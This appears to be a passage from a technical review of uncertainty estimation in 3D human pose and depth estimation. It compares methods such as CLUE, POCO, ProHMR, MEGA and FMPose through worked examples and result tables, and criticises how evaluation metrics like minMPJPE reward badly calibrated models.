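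Generative models can also avoid averages by producing one sharp depth map instead of a blend of several. *Pixel-Perfect Visual Geometry Estimation* (2026) attributes flying pixels in ordinary regression to "mean-prediction bias", and those in most generative models to compression of the depth map, which loses the sharp edges. The paper's own model avoids this compression, but when applied directly to video, it produced depth that flickered from frame to frame.

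### A mug with its handle out of sight

Averaging the possible orientations of an object may be harmless or absurd, depending on what is hidden. Take a plain mug with a radius of 4 cm and a handle that reaches 7 cm from the centre. A distant camera at the height of the mug cannot see the handle if it points within about 35 degrees of directly away from the camera. If every direction in that range is equally likely, the average is directly away from the camera. This is a possible orientation, and its error is at most about 35 degrees, or about 4 cm at the tip of the handle.

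Now suppose that the mug stands on a shelf between two other cups, which cover its left and right edges, and that the handle is equally likely to point left or right. If the programmer measures angles from the direction of the camera, the two possible angles are −90 and 90 degrees. Their average is 0, so the predicted handle points at the camera, where the photograph shows smooth china. If the programmer measures from the opposite direction, the predicted handle points straight back. If the network predicts the direction as an arrow, the two possible arrows average to zero, which has no direction. The prediction therefore depends on how the programmer chose to represent the direction, and it is either wrong by 90 degrees or undefined.

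This would have little effect on an error averaged over the object's surface. Suppose the handle makes up 10% of the surface, and its predicted points lie 2 cm on average from the nearest point of the real mug. The round body looks the same from every side, so its predicted points fit perfectly. The average distance is then 2 mm, even though a robot that reached for the handle would miss it.

### Four kinds of failure and what average error detects

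The failures in these tests fall into four groups, and average error is a poor detector of most of them.

| Failure | Example | Effect on average error | A measure that detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | A depth point between the chair and the wall | Small, and squared error even favours it | The share of edge points that lie between surfaces |
| Incoherence | A forearm that is too short for the upper arm | None beyond the distance of the misplaced joint | Bone lengths, joint limits and collisions |
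| Instability between frames | A still hand that jumps back and forth | None, if every frame is equally wrong | Changes in position from frame to frame |
| Confident error | A perfectly smooth floor with the wrong slope | Shows the error but not the lack of warning | The coverage of stated error ranges |

Averaged and incoherent predictions can overlap, since an average of two poses is often incoherent. But the average of the possible positions of a handle hidden behind a mug is coherent, and a model can produce an incoherent pose without averaging, for example by placing a hand inside a table that it failed to detect.

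Lino and colleagues report only one score for BlendMimic3D, MPJPE, so readers can't tell whether the noisy joints led to shortened limbs, trembling limbs or realistic limbs in the wrong place. An animator could perhaps use realistic limbs in the wrong place, but not shortened or trembling ones.

Per-frame position error does not measure instability. Suppose a wrist estimate alternates from frame to frame between 50 mm too near the camera and 50 mm too far away. Its error is 50 mm in every frame, the same as for a wrist that is always 50 mm too near, but at 30 frames per second it appears to move at 3 metres per second while the real hand is still. A model that processes each frame separately has nothing to prevent such jumps. *SAM-Body4D* (2025), which repairs the hidden parts of a video before estimating the body, includes examples in which SAM 3D Body copes with small occlusions but produces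 distorted, unstable bodies once most of the person is covered. The paper shows this in pictures but does not measure it.

Confident errors are the hardest to notice without the correct answer, because the output looks good. Jiang describes single-camera networks that render a flat floor as a perfectly flat plane tilted by several degrees, though this is an observation from field work without published data. In a measured example, SAM 3D Body's average error is more than three times as large for severely truncated people as for people seen from an average viewpoint, yet the model returns an equally complete surface for both.

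## The same network trained with and without uncertainty

Predicting a variance could help users spot confident errors. It might also make the predicted poses more accurate, because it changes how strongly each training example affects the network. To test this, researchers train the same network on the same images twice, once with an ordinary loss and once with a loss that includes a predicted variance.

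Shukla and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of this kind for human bodies. Their method, Closed-form Local Uncertainty Estimation (CLUE), converts uncertainty about joint rotations and body shape into an error bar for every point on the body's surface.

### From joint angles to points on the skin

A network such as SAM 3D Body outputs rotations and shape parameters, so the simplest way to add uncertainty is to predict a variance for each of those values. But a user can't tell from a σ of 5 degrees at the shoulder how far off the hand may be. Earlier methods drew about 100 bodies from the predicted distribution and measured how much the position of each surface point varied between them. CLUE approximates the same spread with a formula.

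The derivation starts from the law of total variance. Let $X_i$ be the position of surface point $i$ in the standard pose, after the adjustments for shape and expression, and let $v_i'$ be its position once the joints have turned by the pose θ. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(v_i') = E_X\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(v_i' \mid X_i)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_X\big(E_\theta[v_i' \mid X_i]\big)$$

The first term is the spread caused by uncertain rotations, and the second is the spread caused by uncertain shape and expression.

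For the rotations, CLUE uses the lever arm $\ell_{i,a}$, which runs from joint $a$ to the point. A small rotation $\delta\omega_a$ of the joint moves the point by approximately the cross product $\delta\omega_a \times \ell_{i,a}$. The movement is at right angles to the lever arm and proportional to its length. Only joints between the point and the root of the skeleton contribute, and CLUE adds their variances.

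In the earlier example of a straight arm, a σ of 5 degrees at the shoulder produces a σ of 2.6 cm at the elbow and 5.2 cm at the wrist, which is 30 cm farther along. A σ of 10 degrees at the elbow joint, in the same direction, contributes another σ of 5.2 cm at the wrist. The two variances add, so the wrist's total σ is √(5.2² + 5.2²) ≈ 7.4 cm. The elbow's σ stays at 2.6 cm because bending a joint does not move the joint itself.

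The shape term is simpler because each point's position in the standard pose depends linearly on the shape numbers. If uncertainty about arm length gives the wrist's position a σ of 2 cm along the arm in the standard pose, CLUE rotates this spread to lie along the arm in its predicted pose.

For the body model that SAM 3D Body uses, the calculation took 10.9 milliseconds on one processor. Drawing 100 samples took 682 milliseconds, and the standard error-propagation formula, which needs the derivative of every surface point with respect to every parameter, took 3.3 seconds. CLUE is therefore fast enough to use at every training step.

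### What the approximation leaves out

CLUE treats the movement of each point as a straight line, although a rotating hand follows an arc. For a 60 cm arm and a σ of 10 degrees, its formula gives a sideways spread of 10.5 cm, close to the exact value of 10.3 cm. For a σ of 60 degrees, it gives 63 cm instead of 40 cm. It also misses a spread of about 28 cm along the predicted arm, because it assumes that the hand moves only at right angles to the arm. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that CLUE overestimates variances, particularly in extreme poses. Errors for a completely hidden limb could be large enough for this to matter.

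CLUE also assumes that errors at different joints are independent. Suppose a bag hides a man's elbow, but his hand is visible on a table. The shoulder and elbow angles are both uncertain, but only combinations that leave the hand on the table are possible. CLUE adds the two uncertainties and gives the visible hand a large σ. The network could avoid this by predicting smaller variances for both angles, but the elbow's σ would then be too small.

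Two other simplifications probably matter less. When CLUE calculates the effect of uncertain shape, it keeps the joints at their positions on a body of average predicted shape. It also leaves out the corrections for how flesh deforms around a bent joint, which move the surface by about 0.5 cm, compared with about 15 cm for the pose itself.

### How the comparison was set up

Shukla and colleagues trained the SAM 3D Body architecture from random starting weights, except for its image encoder, which they kept frozen. They trained every version for 30,000 steps of 128 images each, mostly from SA-1B, a collection of varied photographs. The versions with uncertainty used the same small variance head, which takes the decoder's output and the predicted body parameters as input.

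The deterministic version used squared error for the body parameters and 3D joints. The parameter-NLL version replaced the squared error on the parameters with the Gaussian NLL, and CLUE also replaced the squared error on the joints. CLUE's network must therefore predict parameter variances that account for errors in both the parameters and the resulting joint positions.

CLUE calculates a joint's error bar by averaging the standard deviations of the surface points that define the joint. Points around an elbow, for example, move together, so treating them as independent would wrongly let their errors cancel. Shukla and colleagues found that assuming independence made the joint variances 5 to 13 times too small.

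Two other versions replaced the Gaussian for joint rotations. One used the matrix-Fisher distribution, which is bell-shaped and defined directly on rotations, and the other used a normalising flow, which can learn more complicated shapes.

### Accuracy against measured poses

The researchers tested all versions on 3DPW and EMDB, two datasets with measured poses. The errors are in millimetres:

| Training | 3DPW, MPJPE | 3DPW, PA-MPJPE | EMDB, MPJPE | EMDB, PA-MPJPE |
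|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 62.7 | 37.2 | 71.9 | 43.4 |
| Parameter NLL | 57.9 | 35.5 | 66.4 | 41.2 |
| Matrix-Fisher | 58.0 | 35.7 | 68.8 | 42.5 |
| Normalising flow | 58.3 | 35.6 | 68.0 | 41.4 |
| CLUE | 56.1 | 34.9 | 65.4 | 40.8 |
| Released SAM 3D Body | 56.0 | 35.1 | 63.2 | 38.2 |

Every version with uncertainty beat the deterministic one. Parameter NLL accounts for 4.8 mm of CLUE's 6.6 mm improvement on 3DPW, and for 5.5 mm of its 6.5 mm improvement on EMDB. Most of the improvement therefore comes from adding a variance, and a smaller part from carrying it through the body model. The table has only one result per version, so random variation between training runs could explain some of the smaller differences.

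CLUE reduced PA-MPJPE by only 2.3 mm on 3DPW and 2.6 mm on EMDB. PA-MPJPE excludes errors in the body's overall orientation and size, so much of the improvement probably came from reducing those errors rather than from placing individual limbs more accurately.

The deterministic version may also have been a weak baseline. Shukla and colleagues gave nearly all parts of the loss the same weight, so their balance depends on the units. Suppose a typical angle is off by 0.2 radians and a typical joint by 0.05 metres. The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.0025, so the angle arbitrarily counts 16 times as much. The Gaussian NLL removes this imbalance by dividing each squared error by its own variance. Parameter NLL does this only for the parameters, while CLUE also does it for the joints, so better balance could also explain part of CLUE's lead. A deterministic version with carefully tuned weights would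 test this.

### A better loss compared with more data

On 3DPW, CLUE almost exactly matched the released SAM 3D Body, even though Yang and colleagues had included 3DPW's training images in the released model's data. Shukla and colleagues count 3.8 million training images for the released model and 1.2 million for their own versions. On EMDB, which neither model trained on, the released model was 2.2 mm better. Shukla and colleagues suggest that modelling uncertainty helps with ambiguous images but cannot replace examples of unusual poses.

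The difference in data is probably more than threefold. The 3.8 million figure matches the total for nine of the thirteen datasets Yang and colleagues list. The other four, which also supplied images for the hand decoder, contain about 5.2 million more. Yang and colleagues give a total of 7 million images, nearly six times as many as CLUE's network had.

Even so, the comparison does not show that a better loss can replace most of the data. CLUE's training labels for SA-1B probably come from Yang and colleagues' body fits, which start from SAM 3D Body's own predictions. If so, the smaller training set already contains some of what the larger model learned from its additional data. The released model also used a learned uncertainty to weight its joint errors, so its loss was not purely deterministic. It also had labels from several synchronised cameras, which are less noisy than fits to single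 photographs. Training CLUE on the full dataset would show whether its advantage remains with better labels.

### Crowded scenes, with another model as the reference

Shukla and colleagues also tested the networks on five datasets for which they used the released SAM 3D Body's output as the correct answer. The "error" is therefore the distance from another network's prediction. These are the MPJPE values in millimetres:

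| Training | Human3.6M | MPI-INF-3DHP | PoseTrack | CrowdPose | OCHuman | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 19.2 | 25.4 | 24.9 | 33.2 | 55.2 | 31.6 |
| Parameter NLL | 22.6 | 27.9 | 25.4 | 31.3 | 53.1 | 32.0 |
| CLUE | 18.2 | 24.8 | 24.6 | 29.1 | 40.5 | 27.5 |

Parameter NLL did not beat deterministic training on average. It was worse on the first three datasets and better on CrowdPose and OCHuman, where people often block each other from view. After Procrustes alignment, it was better on all five, so it was worse on the first three mainly because of errors in the body's overall orientation or size.

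CLUE did best on all five datasets, but its lead over deterministic training was at most 1 mm on the first three and reached 14.7 mm on OCHuman. OCHuman accounts for about 70% of the improvement in the average. This is the study's best evidence that training with uncertainty helps with occlusion in particular.

The main weakness of the comparison is its reference, SAM 3D Body. If a table hides a wrist, SAM 3D Body has to estimate where it is, and a lower error only means that CLUE's estimate is closer to SAM 3D Body's. Both networks may have learned the same biases from the same labels. If they both place hidden hands on thighs, their predictions would match even when the person is holding a phone.

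### Testing the correlation and AUSE results

The same five datasets provided the tests of predicted uncertainty. The correlation in this table is Pearson's, which measures how closely errors follow a straight-line relation with the predicted σ:

| Training | Pearson correlation (higher is better) | AUSE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter NLL | 0.68 | 0.078 |
| Matrix-Fisher | 0.56 | 0.129 |
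| Normalising flow | 0.69 | 0.077 |
| CLUE | 0.75 | 0.067 |

Part of this correlation may arise because the lever arm gives hands a larger σ than hips in every picture. *POCO* (Dwivedi, Schmid and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in an older sampling method, which always gave high uncertainty to the ends of the limbs. Measuring the correlation again with σ replaced by a map of average errors, the same for every image, would show how much of the 0.75 comes from anatomy alone.

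CLUE's lead over the other methods is harder to explain this way, because the other methods' sampled bodies pass through the same skeleton and have the same lever arms. Shukla and colleagues also calculated Spearman correlations separately for 19 regions of the body, which largely removes the fixed difference between hands and hips. CLUE had the highest correlation in every region.

Shukla and colleagues compute AUSE by ranking whole people by their average σ, so it doesn't test whether the network can identify a hidden arm. They do divide it by each dataset's average error, so smaller errors alone don't improve the score.

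The reference poses are still a problem. If SAM 3D Body's predictions for hidden hands follow a pattern, a network trained on similar labels can learn to reproduce them and predict a small σ. The measured error would also be small, so the correlation would look good even though both networks were wrong about the hand. A better test would use synthetic scenes or motion capture and score the hidden joints separately.

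Shukla and colleagues also searched for photographs in which one limb was much more uncertain than the rest of the body. To compare methods fairly, they converted each σ into a percentile for that method and surface point. CLUE highlighted blurred or hidden limbs, while the other methods spread their uncertainty over most of the body. But they appear to have chosen the images using CLUE's uncertainty values, which would favour CLUE. Choosing photographs by marking hidden limbs by hand would be fairer.

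They also released a version of SAM 3D Body with error bars. They froze the original network and trained only a variance head for 10,000 steps, so the predicted poses do not change. They don't describe training it on held-out images, so the error bars could be too narrow for new photographs.

### Covering the mouth in a headset

In another demonstration, Shukla and colleagues used CLUE to track the lower face with a camera inside a virtual-reality headset. As something gradually covered the mouth, the predicted σ around the mouth rose. A headset could use this signal to pause face tracking or switch to another sensor until the mouth is visible again.

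This is a useful check, because a network that gave the mouth the same σ in every image would fail it. However, the published evidence is a short series of pictures from an internal dataset. It does not include the true position of the covered mouth, so it can't show whether a σ of 5 mm corresponds to errors of about 5 mm. It also doesn't show how often the system would pause for no reason, or whether it would react to an unfamiliar object. Recording the mouth with a second, unobstructed camera would make all of this measurable.

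### An earlier comparison with smaller gains

POCO, the method of Dwivedi and colleagues, added uncertainty to three existing body regressors, HMR-EFT, PARE and CLIFF. Adding a Gaussian variance to HMR-EFT reduced the MPJPE on 3DPW only from 92.5 to 92.3 mm. Replacing the Gaussian with a normalising flow gave 91.2 mm. The full method, which also adapts the flow to each image and uses the predicted pose to estimate the variance, reached 88.5 mm. The correlation between predicted uncertainty and error rose from 0.31 for the Gaussian to 0.52.

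Dwivedi and colleagues took trained regressors and trained them for another 50,000 steps. The extra training could explain some of the improvement, unless the original regressors also received it. It probably doesn't explain all 4 mm, because the Gaussian version presumably had the same schedule and improved by only 0.2 mm.

The gain from the Gaussian is much smaller than the 4.8 mm that Shukla and colleagues found on the same dataset. HMR-EFT already had a tuned loss, whereas Shukla and colleagues trained from scratch with nearly equal loss weights. This fits the idea that predicting a variance helps partly by balancing the loss, though the networks, labels and training schedules also differed.

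POCO's gains were not consistently larger under occlusion. It reduced PARE's error by 1.7 mm on 3DPW and by 1.5 mm on a selection of its occluded scenes, where both versions used a different image encoder. On 3DOH, another occlusion dataset, it reduced the error by 2.3 mm.

Dwivedi and colleagues also used the uncertainty to choose new training data. They ran POCO on unlabelled videos and kept only the poses with low uncertainty as labels. Retraining on these reduced the HMR-EFT version's error from 88.5 to 87.3 mm. But any added images may have helped. Retraining on a randomly chosen set of the same size would show how much the uncertainty contributed.

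### Using uncertainty only to weight the training

*UT-HMR* (Wang, Rambhatla and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of weighting alone. Its network finds every player in an image of a sports match and returns a single pose for each. It also predicts a covariance matrix for each pose, but uses the matrix only during training.

The pose has 144 numbers, six for each of 24 joint rotations, so a full covariance matrix would have 10,440 distinct entries. Wang and colleagues found that two patterns of error accounted for 39% of the variance in an earlier network's mistakes. They therefore represent the matrix as

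$$\Sigma = LL^\top + \mathrm{diag}(d)$$

where $L$ has two columns that describe errors shared between joints, and $d$ contains a separate variance for each number. This requires only 432 values.

The Gaussian NLL trains the covariance but does not directly change the predicted pose. The covariance influences the pose through an additional L1 loss on joint positions, which weights each joint by the inverse of its average variance, scaled so that the weights average 1. If three joints have average variances of 1, 1 and 4, their weights are 1.33, 1.33 and 0.33. A stop-gradient blocks gradients through the weights, so the network cannot learn to lower this loss by predicting larger variances. An ordinary joint loss still weights all joints equally.

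On an ice hockey dataset, training with uncertainty reduced the MPJPE for single images from 44.5 to 43.9 mm. Adding the previous and next frames without uncertainty reduced it to 43.5 mm, and using both the extra frames and uncertainty reduced it to 42.4 mm. The labels came from SAM 3D Body, so these errors also partly measure agreement with another model. On 3DPW, which has measured poses, training with uncertainty reduced the error for single images from 63.6 to 62.1 mm.

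With three frames, equal weights gave an error of 43.5 mm, and larger weights for the joints with larger errors gave 43.4 mm. Giving more weight to reliable joints reduced the error to 42.4 mm. Reversing those weights, so that uncertain joints counted more, also reduced it, to 42.8 mm. If the benefit came only from ignoring unreliable joints, the reversed weights should have given a larger error than equal weights.

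Much of the gain therefore seems to come from something else. The loss for the covariance can still change the shared layers, so predicting it may help those layers learn useful features. The result for equal weights is identical to the result without a covariance output on all three measures that Wang and colleagues report, so both probably come from the same network. If so, the experiment lacks a version that predicts a covariance but weights all joints equally.

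The weights may also target the wrong joints. They are based on the variance of each joint's own rotation, but a wrist's position depends on the rotations of the shoulder and elbow. In CLUE, an uncertain shoulder makes the wrist uncertain too, whereas in UT-HMR, the wrist could still have a high weight. This might be another reason reversing the weights had so little effect.

### Ambiguity or down-weighting

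A network with a single Gaussian output represents ambiguity only as a wider error bar. As the derivation of the Gaussian loss showed, an ideal network would predict the same mean with or without a variance. Any gain in accuracy must therefore come from how the variances affect training, through the weighting of examples, the balance between the parts of the loss when it has several, or the features in the shared layers.

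The loss also doesn't separate ambiguous images from noisy labels. The labels for similar-looking images can vary because a table hides the wrist, whose true position differs between them, or because an annotator misplaces visible wrists at random. In both cases, the network predicts a larger variance and learns less from those examples.

The present evidence favours these training effects over any special ability to reason about hidden limbs. But it does not show which effect matters most, and the large gain on OCHuman still needs an explanation. Training three more versions of Shukla and colleagues' network would separate the possibilities:

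| Version | What a result close to CLUE's would suggest |
|---|---|
| No variance output, but fixed weights for each image and joint, copied from a trained CLUE network | Down-weighting uncertain examples is enough |
| No variance output, and one tuned weight per parameter and joint, the same for every image | The balance of the loss is enough |
| A variance output, but equal weights when training the pose | Predicting uncertainty improves the shared features |

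The test should use synthetic images, so that the true position of every hidden joint is known, and report errors for hidden and visible joints separately. Down-weighting should mainly improve predictions for visible joints, and for hidden ones only where a more accurately placed elbow or shoulder helps to locate them. If CLUE still placed hidden wrists more accurately than the version with copied weights when both located the visible joints equally well, that would be good evidence that modelling the uncertainty itself improves the prediction.

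## Models that output several answers

When a forearm could point towards or away from the camera, a Gaussian error bar shows that the predicted depth may be off by 20 cm, but not that only two depths are possible. A model can represent both poses by outputting a small fixed number of answers, as ManiPose does, or by learning to turn random numbers into poses. Running the second kind of model many times gives a set of samples. If the model is good, the forearm points towards the camera in about half of them, away from it in the other half, and almost never in between. Each sample is a complete body, so a hidden elbow and wrist can shift together from one sample to the next.

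### Reshaping a Gaussian

A normalising flow is a reversible function $f$ that turns a list of random numbers $z$, drawn from a standard Gaussian, into an answer $x$. Because $f$ is reversible, the model can also compute how probable any given answer is:

$$p_X(x) = p_Z(z)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right|^{-1}$$

The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches space around $z$. Where $f$ stretches a region to ten times its size, the density falls to a tenth. For the forearm, $f$ could send most negative values of $z$ to depths near −20 cm and most positive values to depths near +20 cm. It would then stretch a narrow band around zero across the gap. A little probability always remains in the gap because $f$ is continuous.

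ProHMR (Kolotouros et al., 2021) applied this idea to body pose. An image encoder summarises the photograph as a vector $c$, and the flow turns $z$ and $c$ into SMPL joint rotations. Body shape and camera remain point estimates, because accurate shape labels for photographs were not available. Training minimises the NLL of the labelled pose, which is easy to compute with the formula above. To sample a pose, the user draws a new $z$ and applies $f$ once.

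ProHMR's flow scales volume by the same factor for every $z$, so a pose's density depends only on how far its $z$ is from zero. The most probable pose is therefore $f(0; c)$, and no search is needed to find it.

This convenience comes with limitations that the paper does not discuss. If the density always falls as $z$ moves away from zero, it can have only one peak. The distribution can still take a dumbbell shape, with most of the probability in the two ends, but the peak may then lie in the thin bar between them. In the flow as the paper defines it, the stretch factor is also the same for every image, so the region containing 90% of the probability always has the same volume. To widen the distribution for a hidden wrist, the flow has to narrow it somewhere else. Some of that narrowing can happen in redundant dimensions, because the flow describes each rotation with six numbers when three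 would be enough.

Kolotouros and colleagues also train the pose at $z = 0$ with ordinary regression losses. This extra training lowered the PA-MPJPE on 3DPW from 67.4 mm to 59.8 mm, close to the 59.1 mm of SPIN, a deterministic model. Much of the accuracy of ProHMR's single answer therefore comes from the kind of loss that favours averages and medians. Using the true pose to pick the closest sample gave lower errors, 56.5 mm for the best of 5 and 52.4 mm for the best of 25.

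### Filling in a body piece by piece

*MEGA* (Fiche, Leglaive and colleagues, 2024) represents a body surface with discrete tokens instead of continuous numbers. A separate network, trained on motion capture, encodes the surface as 54 tokens, each drawn from a codebook of 512 entries. Each token describes one part of the body, and a decoder turns the full sequence back into a surface.

MEGA learns to fill in missing tokens. It trains first on motion-capture bodies with some tokens masked and no images, then with features from a photograph as additional input. For each masked position, it outputs a probability for every codebook entry, so it can assign 50% to each of two elbow positions and none to the positions between them.

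To sample a body, MEGA starts with all 54 tokens masked. At each step it draws a candidate for every masked position, keeps some, favouring the more probable ones, and predicts the rest again. With five steps, it keeps 2, 8, 12, 15 and 17 tokens in turn. A token for the hand can therefore depend on the tokens already chosen for the arm.

MEGA also has a deterministic mode, which takes the most probable token at every position in a single pass. This avoids averaging within a token, but it can combine parts of different poses. Suppose there is a 45% chance that a person behind a counter has raised only the left hand, a 45% chance that they have raised only the right, and a 10% chance that they have raised neither. Each hand then has a 55% chance of being down, so choosing the most probable position for each hand separately gives a pose with both hands down, the least likely of the three.

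On 3DPW, the MPJPE in millimetres was as follows for two image encoders:

| Encoder | 1 sample | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 25 | Deterministic mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.2 | 78.0 | 76.4 | 73.9 | 76.3 |
| HRNet | 69.9 | 66.1 | 64.9 | 63.6 | 68.5 |

With the weaker encoder, the model needed about ten samples to match the accuracy of the deterministic answer, even when the true pose was used to choose which sample to count. Five were enough with the stronger encoder.

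Fiche and colleagues also averaged the samples, on a tenth of the 3DPW images. The MPJPE was 70.05 mm for the average of 100 samples and 69.95 mm for the deterministic answer, and the two surfaces were only about 8 mm apart. Averaging 100 samples therefore gives roughly the same body as a single pass, but takes many times the computation.

The same experiment suggests that MEGA's samples are too similar. If they were spread as widely as the true answers, a single sample would have twice the squared error of the average, because its own spread would add to that of the truth, and its distance error would be about 40% larger. But the PA-MPJPE was 44.4 mm for one sample and 43.6 mm for the average of 100. (PA-MPJPE is the fairer measure here, because MEGA does not sample the direction the body faces.) The samples had a standard deviation of only 12.9 mm. Fiche and colleagues propose using this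 spread as a measure of uncertainty, and in their pictures it is larger for hidden arms and unusual poses. The spread may well rank body parts correctly, but it appears to be much too small.

### Flow matching in FMPose

Le, Melnyk and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching for Probabilistic Monocular 3D Human Pose Estimation*, present FMPose, a lifting network that moves a random skeleton gradually towards a plausible one. In training, the method pairs a random starting point $x_0$ with a true pose $x_1$ and draws a straight line between them:

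$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The velocity along this line is $x_1 - x_0$. The network is trained with a squared-error loss to predict this velocity from the current point $x_t$, the time $t$ and a summary $c$ of the 2D evidence.

Squared error returns an average here too, but it averages the velocities at one particular point, and the position of that point indicates where the sample is heading. For example, the forearm has possible depths of +20 and −20 cm, and the starting depths have a standard deviation of 10 cm. A sample that has reached +9 cm halfway through would have started at −2 cm if it is heading to +20 cm, which is an ordinary starting value. To be heading to −20 cm, it would have to have started at 38 cm, nearly four standard deviations out. The average velocity therefore points almost exactly towards +20 cm, and the sample ends up there.

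FMPose takes its 2D evidence from heatmaps, in which a detector assigns each image position a score for containing a given joint. Most earlier lifters used only the highest-scoring position. FMPose uses the top 48 for each joint, so if the detector gives high scores to two places for a wrist, FMPose can use both. A graph network learns which joints are informative about each other and compresses these positions into 64 numbers. Using only the highest-scoring position raised the error from 41.7 to 43.8 mm on Human3.6M.

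FMPose produces a pose by following the predicted velocities in 25 steps. It generates 200 poses in 36 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card. Its main competitor, a diffusion model called DiffPose, takes 17.5 milliseconds, but a seven-step version of FMPose takes 10.5 milliseconds and is at least as accurate.

The table gives the MPJPE in millimetres. The ambiguous images are those where the detector was very uncertain about at least one joint, often because of occlusion.

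| Model | One answer | Best of 200 | Best of 200, ambiguous images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPose | 64.5 | 44.2 | 66.5 |
| FMPose, top 48 positions | 58.9 | 41.7 | 60.0 |
| FMPose, 48 positions drawn at random by score | 62.3 | 42.6 | 58.9 |

Drawing positions at random was slightly better on the ambiguous images and worse on the rest. Le and colleagues explain that random drawing includes more low-scoring positions, which help when a joint is hard to see but otherwise add noise.

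To produce a single answer, FMPose starts from zero instead of a random skeleton. For one quantity, such as the wrist's depth, samples stay in the same order as they move, so zero, the middle starting value, ends at the median of the answers. If two depths have odds of 80:20, the median is the likelier one. At even odds, the velocities towards the two depths cancel, and an ideal model would leave the wrist at 0, in the empty space between them. A whole skeleton follows no such simple rule, but starting from zero does not guarantee a plausible pose.

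In the published pictures, FMPose's samples for a hidden hand spread out along the camera's line of sight, as they should. Across three unfamiliar datasets, the samples' average standard deviation was 29.1 mm, compared with 70.5 mm for DiffPose. Le and colleagues present the narrower spread as an advantage, but it is one only if the errors are correspondingly small. On MPI-INF-3DHP, the average spread was 35.3 mm, yet 14.7% of the joints were more than 150 mm from the truth, an error of over four standard deviations that should be extremely rare. The spread may be much larger at difficult joints, but the paper has no calibration test to show whether it matches the errors.

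### Why the best of 200 rewards the wrong spread

Pierzchlewicz and colleagues found that, for human poses, minMPJPE penalizes models that spread their samples widely, even though it counts only the closest sample.

The cause is the number of dimensions. A skeleton with 15 joints has 45 coordinates. Suppose that the true value of each varies around its mean with a standard deviation of σ, and that a model knows the mean. If all its samples are at the mean, their squared distance from the truth is about 45σ². If the samples have the correct spread, each differs from the mean in its own random direction, which is almost never the direction of the truth. Their variance adds to that of the truth, and a typical squared distance is 90σ². A rough calculation gives the following, in units of σ²:

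| Standard deviation of the samples | Squared distance, typical sample | Squared distance, best of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.4σ | 52 | about 38 |
| σ (correct) | 90 | about 51 |

Two hundred samples are far too few to cover a 45-dimensional space, so samples from the correct distribution score worse than 200 copies of the mean. A distribution with less than half the correct spread scores best.

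Pierzchlewicz and colleagues ran this experiment as a simulation, fixing the mean at its true value and adjusting only the spread to minimise the error of the best sample. With 45 dimensions and 200 samples, the best spread was too narrow, and the resulting distribution scored better than the true one on minMPJPE but worse on NLL. With few dimensions and many samples, the best spread was too wide, because the samples fill the space and a few extra outliers don't raise the minimum error.

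Averaging the error over all samples, instead of taking the best, is no solution because it penalizes variation among the samples. The expected squared error is the variance of the truth, plus the variance of the samples, plus the squared error of their mean, so it is smallest when the samples are identical. ProHMR's training loss has a similar effect. It includes the average distance between the projected samples and the labelled 2D joints, which rewards a narrow spread in the image plane.

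### Noise that knows nothing about the image

A test on Human3.6M shows how much a model can improve this score without learning anything about ambiguity. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues used SimpleBaseline, a 2017 lifting network that returns one pose, without changing it. They generated 200 poses by adding Gaussian noise to its output. The noise had the same spread for every image, and they chose this spread in two ways. A lower ECE means better calibration.

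| Model | Samples | minMPJPE (mm) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBaseline, as published | 1 | 62.9 | – |
| With noise tuned for minMPJPE | 200 | 54.8 | 0.42 |
| With noise tuned for likelihood | 200 | 60.1 | 0.07 |
| Variational autoencoder (2019) | 200 | 46.7 | 0.36 |
| ProHPE, a normalising flow (2021) | 200 | 44.3 | 0.18 |

The noise does not depend on whether a wrist is hidden or visible, yet it lowered the error by about 8 mm. Some of the difference between FMPose's 58.9 mm for one answer and 41.7 mm for the best of 200 must come from the same effect. The two noise models also rank in opposite orders on minMPJPE and calibration, so a researcher who selected by minMPJPE would choose the badly calibrated one.

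The good ECE of the second noise model should not impress anyone either, because its uncertainty is the same for every image.

### A flow trained on missing joints

Pierzchlewicz and colleagues also built their own flow, cGNF, which learns from the likelihood. Its input is a graph of detected 2D joints that omits any joint the detector cannot locate well. During training, they randomly removed joints so that only 20 to 80% remained, and they also trained the model with no joints at all. The same network can therefore describe poses in general, or poses given a few or all of the joints.

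| Model | All joints, minMPJPE (mm) | All joints, ECE | Occluded joints, minMPJPE (mm) | Occluded joints, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProHPE | 44.3 | 0.18 | 51.1 | 0.26 |
| cGNF | 57.5 | 0.08 | 47.0 | 0.07 |
| cGNF with a regression loss on one pose | 53.0 | 0.08 | 41.8 | 0.03 |
| The same, about ten times larger | 48.5 | 0.23 | 39.9 | 0.07 |

cGNF had the larger error over all joints and the smaller one on occluded joints. It is tempting to conclude that good calibration pays off exactly where joints are hidden. But scoring hidden joints alone leaves only a few coordinates per image, and in few dimensions minMPJPE favours a wide spread. This would also explain why cGNF's error is lower for occluded joints than for all joints. The better evidence is the ECE of 0.07, against 0.26 for ProHPE, because a spread that was merely wide would not score well on it.

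Making cGNF larger improved its minMPJPE but worsened its calibration, raising overall ECE from 0.08 to 0.23. Judged by minMPJPE alone, the larger model would look better. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues recommend comparing minMPJPE only among well-calibrated models.

Later papers have mostly not followed this advice. Le and colleagues report minMPJPE and two scores based on how many joints or poses fall within a given distance of the truth. *Flexible Geometric Guidance for Probabilistic Human Pose Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the minimum error over its samples, "following previous works". *CQF-HMR* (2026) adds the average distance of the samples from their mean, separately for visible and hidden joints. This shows whether the samples are more spread out for hidden joints, but not whether the spread is the right size.

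*MHE-Former* (2026) also reports the error of its best hypothesis and compares it with single-answer models. Its PA-MPJPE on the ambiguous images of Human3.6M was 42.5 mm. HMR2.0b, which returns one pose, scored 44.2 mm after the same training and 42.8 mm after training on much more data. So even when the ground truth was used to select its best answer, MHE-Former was less than 2 mm better than HMR2.0b.

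### Hidden wrists in plain view

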